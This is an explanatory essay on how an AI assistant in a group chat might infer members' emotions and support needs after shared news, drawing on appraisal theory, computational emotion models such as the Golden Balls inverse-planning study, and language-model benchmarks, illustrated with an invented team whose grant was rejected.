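# How an AI System in a Human Group Can Predict What People Want Emotionally After an Event, and Where Such Predictions Fail

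## The task, its parts and an example

Predicting what people want emotionally after an event means working out how each person feels about it and what response they would like from others. People do this constantly. For example, a manager who has to announce a budget cut thinks beforehand about who will take it badly and who would rather hear it in private. In *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) call reasoning about other people's emotions "affective cognition" and review attempts to model it computationally.

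AI assistants now have a version of the same task. An assistant built on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, usually talks with one person at a time. In a group chat it writes to several people, who all read what it posts and may have taken the same news quite differently. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described a feature that let friends, relatives or colleagues share one conversation with the company's assistant, which judged from the context when to reply and when to stay quiet. OpenAI offered the feature for tasks such as planning trips and drafting outlines, but a group that plans together also gets bad news together, and the assistant then has to decide whether to reply. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could create or join such a chat from July 9, 2026, though the company says it is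 still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative.

### An invented team

In an invented example, a team of four people has an AI assistant in its shared chat. The team learns that a funder has rejected its application. Ana, who led the application, expected it to succeed, while Ben expected it to fail. Dana, who joined last month, answers the news with a joke. Chidi, who has been privately hoping to leave the team, says nothing.

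The assistant can see the messages, the time of each message and the members' roles. It therefore knows that Ana led the bid and that Dana is new, and it can see the joke and Chidi's silence. It doesn't know that Chidi hopes to leave, or what the four have said to one another on the phone, over lunch or in private messages. It can know the members' expectations, such as Ana's confidence and Ben's lack of it, only if their chat messages state or reveal them.

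Chidi's silence is the hardest item in the record to interpret. He may be upset, relieved, in a meeting or on the phone to Ana, and the chat would look the same in each case. A richer history would help, but a designer may have good reasons to withhold it. For example, OpenAI kept memory from users' private conversations out of ChatGPT's group chats, so even if a member had confided in ChatGPT about leaving, the assistant would not have had that information in the group.

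### From the event to the reply

Here, an event is something that happens to one or more members of a group and that they may care about. Each member appraises the event by judging it against what they wanted and expected. The appraisal produces a feeling, which, together with their other goals that day, makes them want some response from others. The assistant then chooses what to do, which may be to post nothing.

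Ong and colleagues give the first part of this chain a fairly exact form. In their model, an observer uses the outcome of the event (o) and the person's beliefs (b) and desires (d) to estimate the probability of an emotion (e), written P(e | o, b, d). They call this third-person appraisal. The observer reduces the event to a few features that seem to matter to the person, such as whether it served their goals and whether they expected it. Emotions then cause expressions and actions, from which the observer can reason back to their causes. Ong and colleagues sort the inferences this model allows into seven categories, none of which covers what the person would like other people to do. Predicting that requires research on social support and on emotion regulation, which means people's efforts to change what they or others feel.

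Ong and colleagues say that an observer's appraisal can differ from the person's own in two ways. The observer may attend to the wrong features, as when someone applies the emotional norms of one culture to a person from another. Or the observer may be mistaken about the person's beliefs and desires. In their example, Sally receives a glowing performance review. Bob knows that she wants a promotion, so he predicts that she is pleased. If he also knows that she did not expect the review, he predicts that she is surprised. If he wrongly thinks that she had heard about it beforehand, he will fail to predict her surprise, even though he reasons correctly from that belief.

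Now the assistant takes Bob's place. It assumes that Chidi wanted the bid to succeed, because his team applied for the money. It infers that the refusal is a loss to him and has made him sad. His silence seems to confirm this, since sad people often go quiet. A sad colleague might welcome a kind word, so the assistant posts one, addressed to Chidi by name, where the other three can read it. But if Chidi is mostly relieved, because a funded project would have made it harder to leave, then the assistant's first assumption was wrong, although its later steps were reasonable. Chidi now has to pretend to be disappointed in front of the people he hopes to leave.

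A little arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. The probability that the whole chain is right is a product:

P(all right) = P(appraisal right) × P(feeling right) × P(want right) × P(act right),

where each factor after the first assumes that the earlier links are right. If each factor were 0.8, a made-up figure, the product would be about 0.41. That is not quite the chance of a good reply, because a wrong inference can still land on a good act. An assistant that took Chidi to be crushed, and guessed that crushed people want to be left alone, would have done just what he wanted. So a reply that goes down well is rather weak evidence that the assistant understood anyone.

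It helps to carry uncertainty from one link to the next. An assistant that puts 60 percent on disappointment and 40 percent on something else, and keeps both estimates, can look for a reply that would be tolerable in either case. If it treats disappointment as certain at the second link, it can't recover the other possibility at later links.

### Feeling, wanting, needing and endorsing

The question "What does Ana need right now?" can refer to at least four things, and an assistant can be right about any one of them and wrong about the rest. The first is her feeling, which may be anger and humiliation. The second is her emotional want, which may be for her colleagues to agree that the reviewers were fools. The third is her emotional need, meaning what would help her, which might be a careful look at the reviewers' comments before the next deadline. The fourth is the response she would endorse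 on reflection. A month later, she may be glad that somebody raised those comments, or glad that nobody did until the following morning.

Researchers describe feelings either with words such as "anger" or with positions on scales. Three scales are common. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, arousal is how activated the person is, and dominance is how much in control they feel. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, and differ mostly in dominance. Dejection is also unpleasant, but low in arousal. A system that tracked only valence could not tell an angry Ana from a dejected Ana, though she would probably want a different message in each case.

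Whichever description one uses, somebody has to supply the correct answer to compare a prediction with. A self-report is the person's own statement or rating. An observer label is someone else's judgement of what the person feels or wants, and datasets often treat it as the truth. *Computational model mimics humans' ability to predict emotions* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2023) reports on a model that predicts the emotions of game-show contestants from what they wanted, what they expected, what happened and who was watching. The researchers trained its emotion component on observers' predictions of how contestants would feel, and they stress that it models how observers reason about emotions, not how people actually feel. A high score for such a model means that it agrees with observers. Ten observers reading the team's chat might all label Chidi "disappointed", and a model that agreed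 with all ten would be wrong about Chidi. Self-reports can be unreliable too. Dana, one month into the job, may type "I'm fine" to the group whether or not she is.

People can want several types of support after an event. Emotional support is care and listening, and informational support is advice. Practical help means doing something, such as rewriting the budget table, and company means being around, perhaps while talking about something else. People can also want to be left alone, an option that a system built to offer support may easily omit.

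Tran, Greenaway and Kalokerinos (2024), in *Why Do We Engage in Everyday Interpersonal Emotion Regulation?*, asked 399 people in the United Kingdom to recall the last time they had turned to someone to feel better, and to tick their reasons from a list. Of all the reasons ticked, 22.0 percent were validation, comfort or reassurance, 18.9 percent simply wanting to feel better, 17.5 percent venting, 17.2 percent advice or another perspective, and 9.9 percent distraction. No reason came near a majority, and comfort led advice by less than five points. People ticked between two and three reasons each on average, so a system that must choose a single label will often miss part of what someone wants. Tran and colleagues later dropped venting and distraction from the list because neither fitted their definition of a motive as a desired outcome, but knowing that someone wants to vent or be distracted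 is still useful to an assistant choosing a reply.

What a person wants can differ from what they need. Distraction can be welcome and bring relief, but *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?* (Pauw, Kirin and Righetti, 2026) notes from earlier research that the relief is typically short-lived, because the person has not worked through what happened. Help with solving the problem can reduce distress when it removes the cause, but people can resist it when it comes as unsolicited advice.

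Developers have begun to take positions on what an assistant should aim at when the two conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company intends its Claude models to behave, rejects "pleasing the user" as an account of helpfulness and asks for care for people's "deep interests and intentions". It also asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two demands conflict whenever Ana wants agreement but would benefit from the reviewers' comments. Aiming for what Ana would endorse on reflection partly resolves the conflict, because she remains the judge but judges on a calmer day and with more information. However, that day comes after the reply, so the assistant has to guess what she would approve of, and overriding her stated want because of that guess can become manipulative.

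### Wanting something other than to feel better

A simpler approach is to assume that people who feel bad want to feel better, and there is good evidence for this. In *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, Tran, Greenaway and colleagues (2023) had 171 people keep a diary for a week about their most significant social interaction each day. When participants used other people to change their own feelings, they were trying to feel better 93 percent of the time. Across this study and a second one with 239 people, participants aimed to make themselves or someone else feel worse only 3 to 4 percent of the time.

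The psychologist Maya Tamir has argued that the rule is incomplete. In *What do people want to feel and why?* she proposes that people weigh a feeling's immediate benefits against its later ones, and may prefer a useful emotion, even an unpleasant one, when the later benefits are larger. Tamir, Mitchell and Gross (2008) tested this in *Hedonic and Instrumental Motives in Anger Regulation*. Participants preferred activities that would make them angrier only if they expected a confrontational task. They showed no such preference for activities that would make them more excited. Anger also improved performance, but only in the confrontational task. If Ana means to appeal against the refusal this afternoon, her anger may be useful, and an assistant that soothes her would be working against her.

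*Why Do People Regulate Their Emotions?* (Tamir, 2016) divides such motives into hedonic and instrumental ones. Hedonic motives concern how the emotion itself feels. Instrumental motives concern what else the emotion might bring, and they can be behavioral (getting something done), social (shaping a relationship), epistemic (finding something out) or eudaimonic (meaning and a sense of who one is). Dana's joke could well have a social motive, if she is trying to show that she belongs.

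People also report these motives in daily life. Kalokerinos, Tamir and Kuppens (2017), in *Instrumental motives in negative emotion regulation in daily life*, asked 114 people each evening for a week about the most negative event of their day. The participants reported performance motives in about one event in three, and social, eudaimonic and epistemic motives in about one in ten. These figures are compatible with the 93 percent because the two studies measured different things. The 93 percent describes the direction in which people wanted their feelings to move, while the evening reports describe their reasons for wanting it. Tamir and Millgram (2017), in *Motivated Emotion Regulation*, distinguish such emotion goals from the higher-order motives they serve. Ben may want to feel better because feeling bad is unpleasant, or because he has a report to finish by five. Both count towards the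 93 percent, but he is likely to want a long sympathetic conversation only in the first case. The studies also covered different events. A day's most significant interaction may have been a happy one, so the evening reports of negative events are probably the closer match to a refused bid.

Even the rare wish to feel worse usually has a purpose. When Tran and colleagues asked about it in 2024, the most common reason people gave was to express how upset they were, followed by wanting a reality check from the other person. Wanting unpleasant feelings isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, either. Tamir and Ford (2012), in *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or feelings that do good?*, found greater well-being among people who wanted more anger or happiness when those emotions were useful and less of them when they were not. This is an association, and it doesn't justify making anyone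 angry for their own good, but it is a reason for an assistant not to treat every unpleasant feeling as a problem to fix.

So a single refusal can produce four different wants in two ways. The members wanted and expected different things from the bid, so they appraise the news differently and feel differently about it. Two members who feel much the same may also have different uses for the feeling. Kalokerinos and colleagues found that instrumental motives varied substantially more within the same person from one event to the next than between people, and had few links with personality traits. An assistant's stored note that Ana likes practical advice would therefore probably be a weak guide to what she wants on the afternoon of the refusal. What she had hoped the bid would bring her and what she has to do next would be better evidence.

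## Predicting how people will feel from what happened

When the refusal arrives, nobody in the team has reacted to it yet. An assistant that wants to know how the four members feel has only the event and what it already knows about them. Appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories, gives it a place to start. Besides a person's goals and expectations, these theories consider a fairly small number of other dimensions, such as who caused the event and whether the person could have influenced it. *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) points out that spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle are all unexpected losses of something (coffee, time or health). An observer who recognizes this doesn't need to remember a separate feeling for every mishap.

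This makes appraisal easy to write as a computer program. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (Ong, Soh and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a function that takes a description of an event and returns one number for each dimension. A second function turns those numbers into emotion ratings. Because the two functions are separate, a researcher can change the list of dimensions without rewriting the rest, or give different groups of people different weights. The hard part is deciding which dimensions to include and getting their values for a real person.

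### A lottery with three prizes

Ong, Zaki and Goodman started with a case where both problems are easy. They recruited 100 people online and showed them stick figures spinning a wheel with three possible cash prizes. After each spin, participants rated how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt, each on a nine-point scale. Each participant saw ten of the 50 combinations of wheel and prize.

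The researchers then asked which features of the spin best predicted these ratings. They tried seven. The first was the amount won. The second was the prediction error, meaning the amount won minus the average prize the wheel would pay over many spins, and the third was the absolute size of that error, ignoring its sign. The other four were the gap to the largest prize, the gap to the smallest, the chance of landing on that sector and how narrowly the spin had missed a neighboring one. Only the first three survived as general predictors, although ratings of surprise also depended on some of the others. For happiness, the fitted equation was

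happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × win + 0.0350 × PE − 0.0177 × |PE|,

where win is the prize in dollars, PE is the prediction error and |PE| is its absolute size.

Suppose a man wins $60. If the wheel paid $40 on average, his prediction error is +20 and the equation gives a happiness of about 7.2. If it paid $80 on average, his prediction error is −20 and the equation gives about 5.8, although he wins $60 either way.

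The last term is there because observers treated shortfalls and windfalls differently. Apart from the effect of the prize itself, each dollar above the expected amount adds 0.0350 − 0.0177, or about 0.017 points of happiness, while each dollar below it removes 0.0350 + 0.0177, or about 0.053 points. So observers assumed that a shortfall matters about three times as much as a windfall of the same size. Economists call this kind of asymmetry loss aversion.

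Near misses also had a small effect on observers' predictions. In pooled data from three of the experiments, observers expected a player who won $60 and only just missed $100 to feel worse than one who landed in the middle of the $60 sector. The difference was equivalent to losing about $2.

Two dimensions accounted for most of the variance in the eight ratings. The first, valence, ran from pleasant to unpleasant and accounted for 59 percent. The second resembled arousal and accounted for 16 percent. Valence correlated strongly with the prediction error (r = 0.74), and the second dimension correlated weakly with the error's absolute size (r = 0.28). A simple system could therefore make a decent first guess at valence from the prediction error alone, at least in a lottery.

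These findings describe what observers expect, not whether a shortfall really hurts three times as much as a windfall pleases. *Surprise* (Mellers, Fincher and colleagues, 2013) offers a theory of people's own reactions, in which surprise affects how good or bad an outcome feels. The theory is used to explain why the pleasure of a gain can be larger than the pain of a comparable loss. An assistant that always applied the observers' rule would get such cases wrong.

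### One refusal and three prediction errors

The same calculation works for the rejected application, if we are willing to put made-up numbers on what each member wanted and expected. Let the value of the grant to a person be positive if they wanted it and negative if they would rather not have it. Then

prediction error = outcome − (probability × value),

where the probability is the chance the person gave to success. A refusal leaves everyone with nothing from the bid, so the outcome is 0 for all of them.

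| Member | Value of the grant | Expected probability | Probability × value | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | −7 |
| Ben | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| Chidi | −4 | 0.5 | −2 | +2 |

Ana and Ben wanted the grant equally, but Ana had counted on it and Ben hadn't, so the news is much worse for her. Chidi had faced an even chance of something he didn't want, and now it won't happen, so his prediction error is positive and he feels relief.

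A model that assumes everyone on the team valued the grant at 10 gets Ana and Ben right. For Chidi it computes 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5, so it predicts that he is more disappointed than Ben. Better information about his expectations wouldn't help. As long as the model gives the grant a positive value for him, probability times value can't be negative, so the prediction error after a refusal can't be positive. Being wrong about whether someone wanted the thing at all reverses the direction of the predicted feeling, while an error about what they expected changes its size.

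An assistant might be unsure which case applies. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Chidi wanted the grant as much as the others did, with a prediction error of −5, and a 20 percent chance that he didn't want it, with an error of +2. The average is −3.6, or moderate disappointment, which isn't how he feels in either case, so the assistant should keep track of both possibilities instead of averaging them.

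This problem doesn't arise in the lottery, because a player almost certainly wants more money. Ong and colleagues say that in more general situations, an observer would have to infer the person's goals before working out a prediction error. To do that, the assistant needs evidence about what people want, such as what they chose to do before the event.

### Inferring what someone wanted from what they chose

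*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that does this for a game show, the same model mentioned earlier in connection with observer labels. On the British program *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly choose Split or Steal to decide who gets a pot of money. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of an audience and typically promise to split.

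Contestants split about half the time, although stealing never pays less than splitting, whatever the other contestant does. Someone who cared only about money would always steal, so the model treats a choice to split as evidence that the person also cares about something else. This method is called inverse planning. The researchers specify how a person with given preferences and beliefs would choose, then work backwards from the choice to infer the preferences and beliefs.

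The forward part starts with expected utility, a measure of how good an option looks to the player before the other contestant's choice is known. In slightly simplified notation, for an anonymous version of the game without an audience, it is

EU(a₁) = Σ π(a₂) × [ωM × ν(Money − m₀) − ωA × ν(Ahead) − ωD × ν(Behind)].

Here a₁ is the player's choice, a₂ is the other contestant's, and Σ sums over the other contestant's two possible choices. The player gives each of these probability π(a₂). Money is what the player would win, and m₀ is what they expected to win before they learned the size of the pot, so a disappointing pot can count as a loss. Ahead is how much more the player would get than the other contestant, and Behind is how much less.

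The weights ωM, ωA and ωD, each between 0 and 1, measure how much the player cares about money, about not taking more than a fair share and about not ending up worse off than the other contestant. The function ν is a logarithm that keeps the sign of the amount, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

Players don't always choose the option with the higher expected utility, so the model turns utilities into probabilities with a rule called softmax:

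P(a₁) = exp(λ × EU(a₁)) / [exp(λ × EU(Split)) + exp(λ × EU(Steal))].

The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The parameter λ sets how consistently the player picks the option with the higher utility. At λ = 0, the player is equally likely to pick either option, and when λ is large, the player almost always picks the one with the higher utility.

In an invented example, the pot is 10 units, money counts at face value, m₀ is 0, λ is 1, and the player thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other contestant will split. The player is fair-minded, with weights ωM = 0.5, ωA = 0.6 and ωD = 0.3.

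If she and the other contestant both split, her utility is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If she splits and he steals, she gets no money and ends up 10 behind him, for a utility of −0.3 × 10 = −3. Her expected utility for splitting is therefore 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.3. Her expected utility for stealing is −0.6, because taking the whole pot from someone who trusted her lowers her utility more than the money raises it. Softmax turns these values into a 71 percent chance that she splits. A player with the same interest in money but no concern for fairness has expected utilities of 1.5 for splitting and 3 for stealing, which give an 18 percent chance of splitting.

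An observer can now work backwards with Bayes's rule, which says how to update a belief in light of evidence:

P(ω, π | a₁) ∝ P(a₁ | ω, π) × P(ω, π).

The probability that a player has certain preferences and beliefs, given their choice, is proportional to how likely that choice is under those preferences and beliefs, multiplied by how common they are among players. If the two kinds of player are equally common, someone who splits is fair-minded with probability 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.18), or about 80 percent. The real model does the same calculation with a continuous range of weights and beliefs instead of two types.

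### Adding the audience

The anonymous game leaves out a reason for splitting that most viewers would think of: the player may want to look decent on television. The full model therefore adds reputation to the expected utility:

EU(public) = EU(a₁) − ρM × ν(E[ωM | a₁] × pot) + ρA × ν(E[ωA | a₁] × pot) + ρD × ν(E[ωD | a₁] × pot).

Each E[ω | a₁] term is what the player expects other people to conclude about that preference from the choice. The ρ weights are how much the player cares about each conclusion, and their signs mean that players want to seem less greedy and more concerned with equality. The size of the pot scales the effect, because a choice over a large sum reveals more about the player. The simulated player therefore has to work out what an observer would infer as part of planning the choice.

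Houlihan and colleagues checked this part separately by asking people to judge a player's motives from a single choice. People's judgments were very similar to the model's output. In both, players who split were rated as less interested in money, more averse to taking an unfair share and less worried about ending up behind than players who stole. People also thought that players who stole cared more about being seen as strong competitors who are hard to take advantage of.

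The reputation terms also matter for the team. Suppose Chidi had volunteered to draft the budget for the bid. A model without these terms would infer that he wanted the grant, which is the mistake that reverses his prediction error. A model with them would include the possibility that he may have wanted his colleagues to think he was committed. One helpful act can't settle which explanation is true, but the model can raise or lower the probability of the second as more evidence comes in.

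### Four appraisals and twenty emotions

Once both choices are public, the model evaluates the result from the player's point of view, using four kinds of appraisal. Achieved utility is how good the outcome is, given the player's preferences. Prediction error is the difference between that and what the player expected. The other two are counterfactuals. One compares the outcome with what would have happened if the other contestant had chosen differently, and the second does the same for the player's own choice.

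If the fair-minded player splits and the other contestant steals, her achieved utility is −3. She had expected 0.3, so her prediction error is −3.3. Her utility would have been 2.5 if he had also split, which is 5.5 higher, and 0 if she had also stolen, which is 3 higher. The model weights each counterfactual by how likely the alternative choice was. It computes these quantities separately for money, each kind of inequality and reputation. Together with a measure of how unexpected the other contestant's choice was, this gives 19 numbers for each simulated player.

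Earlier research suggests which numbers should matter for which emotion. Disappointment and relief involve comparisons with things outside a person's control, while regret, guilt and embarrassment involve comparisons with what the person could have done. These distinctions help predict what Ana will feel, because her prediction error of −7 shows only that the news is very bad for her. If she thinks the reviewers could easily have decided the other way, she is likely to be disappointed. If she thinks a better budget would have won the grant, she may also feel regret. She may be embarrassed too, because she told the whole team that they would get it.

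Houlihan and colleagues learned these links from people's predictions rather than writing them by hand. They had 554 people watch a clip of the show and then judge eight games each. For each game, participants saw a photograph of one player, the size of the pot (from $2 to $207,365) and both players' choices, and predicted how strongly that player would feel each of 20 emotions, including devastation, envy, gratitude and joy. The researchers then fitted weights from the 19 appraisals to the 20 emotions, using a method that pushes weights towards zero unless the data support them. This keeps the result readable because each emotion depends on a limited set of appraisals.

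They also fitted the emotions jointly. An observer who thinks a player hated being left behind will tend to predict both more envy and more embarrassment, so correlations between emotion ratings are evidence about the motives observers attribute to the player.

The learned weights for gratitude make intuitive sense. Players feel more grateful when they win more money, when they win more than they expected, and when the other contestant could have taken advantage of them but didn't. They feel less grateful the more they want to look like fierce competitors. Each of the 20 emotions has a different pattern of weights.

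### What removing parts of the model showed

The researchers tested the model on a new set of 1,512 observers, who made predictions about 20 specific players. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when predictions and ratings match exactly. The full model scored 0.854. They then removed parts of the model to see which ones affected the score.

In one reduced version, simulated players chose at random, so their choices were no evidence of their motives, and the score fell to 0.762. This version couldn't reproduce judgments of surprise at all. Observers thought players were most surprised when they split and the other contestant stole, which makes sense only because people who split usually expect the other person to split too.

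The second reduced version kept only the money won and the prediction error about money, which makes it similar to the lottery model. It scored 0.663. It did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as expected, but more surprisingly, it also did badly on joy. For a pot of a given size, observers predicted about as much joy for a player who shared it as for one who stole it all and got twice the money.

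The next test shows what a simpler system would lose, which may not be obvious from a score of 0.762. The 20 specific players each had a headshot and a short description, such as a doctor volunteering abroad, a software engineer at Google or a city council member about to run for the state senate. Observers rated what each player valued and expected, and the researchers gave those ratings to the model. They then measured how far the predictions for each player differed from those for players in general.

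On these differences, the full model scored 0.439, the version without inverse planning scored 0.089, and the money-only version scored 0.116. So the reduced models could describe how a typical player would feel but could barely distinguish one player from another. For the team, distinguishing between members is most of the task, since all four have received the same news.

Even 0.439 is only a moderate score, partly because observers disagreed about how to adjust their predictions for each player. The observers knew only the engineer's face and job, and from these they inferred that he would mind being taken advantage of more than the councilman would, and so would feel more envy if it happened. Houlihan and colleagues expected the descriptions to evoke stereotypes, and they intended the model to reproduce the resulting predictions. An assistant that used job titles in the same way could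 agree closely with observers and still be unfair to the engineer.

### Agreement with observers and people's real feelings

This model describes how observers reason, and Houlihan and colleagues didn't test it against what the players felt. They note that people's predictions are accurate in some contexts but contain systematic errors in others. If observers overestimate how envious a betrayed player will be, an accurate model of observers will too. The 0.854 is therefore good evidence about the reasoning people use, but it doesn't mean the model is 85 percent accurate about feelings.

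Earlier research that they cite comes closer to the question because it used real-life events. A classifier given people's ratings of 25 appraisal variables picked the emotion that the person had reported, from 14 choices, for 51 percent of 6,000 events. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time, so appraisals clearly carry a lot of information about feelings outside a game show. However, the classifier relied on ratings that people had supplied, and an assistant reading a chat has no such ratings. It would first have to guess, for instance, how much control Ana felt she had over the bid, and any error in that guess would carry over into its prediction of her emotion.

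A single label also leaves out the target of the emotion, which matters for choosing a reply. In their 2018 review, Ong and colleagues contrast John being angry at a bad outcome with John being angry at the unfair process that led to it. These come from different appraisals and are likely to lead to different behavior, yet both would get the same score on an anger scale. Ana may want to draft an appeal if she is furious with the reviewers, but if she is furious with herself, she probably won't want a colleague to list the weaknesses of the application. Ong, Soh and colleagues suggest that a program could return an emotion together with its target, although it would first need a list of possible targets.

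The "Split or Steal" model is also limited to reactions to a known outcome. It leaves out hope and fear, which concern the future. After a refused grant, Ben, whose prediction error is only −2, may be mildly disappointed about the decision but very worried about who will pay his salary next year. An assistant would have to treat next year's salary as a second event, with its own values and probabilities.

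### Language models

The models described so far require someone to reduce the event to a few quantities. That is easy for a game with two choices and a pot of money, but Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant features of most real social situations are much harder to extract. A language model can produce a plausible account of how Ana feels from a plain description of the refusal, without anyone first specifying a list of appraisals or a table of weights. But its assumptions are harder to inspect. In the explicit model, a developer can look up how much Chidi was supposed to value the grant and correct that value. A language model's prediction may depend on the assumption that he wanted the grant, even if that assumption never appears in its output.

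Houlihan and colleagues (2023) thought that language models did not yet come close to the logical and causal reasoning people develop by childhood, and that capturing human social reasoning would require explicit probabilistic models. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) reported results that looked considerably better for language models. It compared GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 with 567 people on 1,280 questions. Those models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study's design is still useful.

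The researchers began with a template in which an outcome and two appraisals together cause an emotion. They had a language model fill it in with 20 background stories. One is about Amy, who is applying to college. It includes which college she wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision and where she gets in, and the question is whether she feels joyful, grateful, frustrated or disappointed. The researchers changed one element at a time to test whether a model's answer changed when it should. In other questions, the model had to work backward, for example from Amy's feelings to the college she had wanted.

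They scored people and models by how often each chose the majority answer. In stories like Amy's, where the appraisals concerned goals and control, the average person inferred the same emotion as the majority of the other participants 64.0 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 did so 62.3 percent of the time. The models agreed with the majority more often than people did on some of the other inferences. For example, Claude scored 86.8 percent at inferring whether a character felt in control, while the average person scored 72.8 percent. Claude did worse than people at inferring whether a character thought an outcome was safe, scoring 60.9 percent to their 70.3 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised agreement by about 7 percentage points overall.

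The measure rewards picking the most popular answer, so the higher scores don't show that a model understood emotions better than people do. Suppose 64 percent of people think Amy is frustrated and the rest choose something else. A system that always picks the most popular answer scores 100 percent on that question, while the average person scores about 64 percent. The system has learned what most people would say, and the 36 percent who answered differently may have been thinking of how they themselves would feel. Because Amy is fictional, none of these answers can be checked against what she actually felt.

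Gandhi and colleagues partly addressed the problem of minority views by drawing 20 answers from each model and comparing their spread with that of people's answers. The models matched people's spread better than a uniform guess did on every type of question. Matching that spread may be the more useful ability for an assistant in a group, because a model that gives some weight to less common reactions might account for Chidi's.

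The test was also easier than the team's situation because the story states what Amy wants. In the chat, nobody has stated what Chidi wants, and the whole prediction about him depends on it. Good performance on such stories shows that a model can infer a likely feeling from known goals, but not that it can work out the goals themselves.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, looked more closely at how language models use appraisals. They wrote 432 short scenarios with the structure of "Split or Steal", set in the game show, a business deal or a romantic commitment. The scenarios varied the two choices, whether the main character thought the result was fair and whom the character held responsible. Four models then chose the character's most likely emotion from six: anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief. Gemma 7B was right 57.9 percent of the time,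 o3-mini 55.6, Mistral 7B 54.0 and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. All four models were small, three of them open and o3-mini tuned for logical reasoning, so these figures are a poor guide to what the largest systems could do even at the time.

The models generally rated anger higher when the character had cooperated and the other person had not, as one would expect. But when a scenario said that the character found the result unfair, some of the models, Gemma in particular, rated anger high regardless of what had happened. They also made little use of who was responsible. Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as a shortcut, in which the model links unfairness to anger instead of working through the whole situation.

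This seems right to me only in part, one might reply on the models' behalf, since appraisal theory itself connects unfairness with anger.

A character who thinks a result was unfair may well be angry even if it favored them financially. But a model that infers anger from the word "unfair" alone can be wrong, because people also use the word when they aren't angry. If Ben writes that the review was unfair, he may be furious, or he may be wearily repeating what he has said about every funder for ten years. His low expectations make the second quite likely.

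Some of the answers that Yeo and Jaidka counted as errors may have been what most people would have said, because the correct answers came from appraisal theory and not from people reporting their feelings. Gandhi and colleagues also assigned emotions from theory when they built their stories, but then compared them with what people said. In the stories about safety and expectedness, the theoretical label matched participants' judgments only 41.5 percent of the time, while participants matched one another 69.4 percent of the time. The two studies used different stories and emotions, so these percentages can't be used to correct Yeo and Jaidka's accuracy scores.

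A developer can partly combine the two approaches by having the assistant ask a language model what the grant might have meant to Chidi, then how likely he thought he was to get it, and only then how he would feel in each case. Step-by-step reasoning improved results in the study by Gandhi and colleagues, which is some reason to expect this to help, though they didn't test this procedure. It would at least put in writing the assumption that Chidi wanted the grant, alongside the alternative that he didn't. The assistant can't tell from the event alone which is true, but it may be able to tell from what Chidi says or does afterwards.

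## Revising the prediction from what people say and show

An hour after the refusal, Dana has made a joke and Chidi has said nothing. From the event alone, the assistant could predict either that Chidi wanted the grant and is disappointed, or that he didn't want it and is relieved. His behavior can help it choose between these predictions only to the extent that he would behave differently in each case. Silence will nearly always seem to fit disappointment, so the assistant also has to consider how well it fits relief and other possible reactions.

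### What an hour of silence is worth

Bayes's rule makes this comparison exact. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that Chidi is distressed. Suppose too that he would stay silent for an hour with probability 0.5 if he were distressed and 0.4 if he were not. The numbers are made up, but they aren't unreasonable for a busy person on a weekday. Then

P(distressed | silent) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.46 ≈ 0.65.

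The assistant has learned almost nothing from the silence, because the ratio of the two probabilities of silence, 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, is close to 1. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. It determines how far the estimate moves, and a ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged.

Chidi's habits therefore matter more than any general tendency of sad people to go quiet. If he normally answers within minutes, and has only a 0.1 probability of staying silent for an hour when nothing is wrong, the same silence raises the estimate to 0.88.

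"Not distressed" also covers two states, since Chidi may be relieved or may not care much. If he is relieved, he has something to hide from his colleagues, so he is more likely to keep quiet. If he doesn't care much, he could easily type "oh well". The table splits the remaining 0.4 between these two states, and their probabilities of silence still average 0.4.

| State | Before the silence | Probability of silence | After the silence |
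|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Relieved | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Unmoved | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The silence has mostly made it less likely that he is unmoved. Distress was three times as probable as relief before the silence and is now two and a half times as probable, so the silence is slight evidence for relief over distress, the distinction that matters most for the reply. An assistant that tracked only "distressed" and "not distressed" would have missed this and become a little more confident that it should send condolences.

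Another mistake is counting the same silence repeatedly. If the assistant checks the chat every hour and multiplies the odds by 1.25 each time, ten checks raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.93. But the hours aren't independent. Whatever kept Chidi quiet in the first hour, such as a day of meetings, probably kept him quiet in the second.

### Combining the event with a smile or a joke

Cues can also conflict with the event. Ong and colleagues give the example of Alice, who knows that a friend has lost his job but sees him smiling. Their rule for combining the two is

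P(e | o, x) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | x) / P(e),

where x is the expression. P(e | o) is the prediction from the event, P(e | x) is what an observer would infer from the expression alone, and P(e) is how common the emotion is in general. The rule divides by P(e) because both predictions already take it into account, and multiplying them would count it twice.

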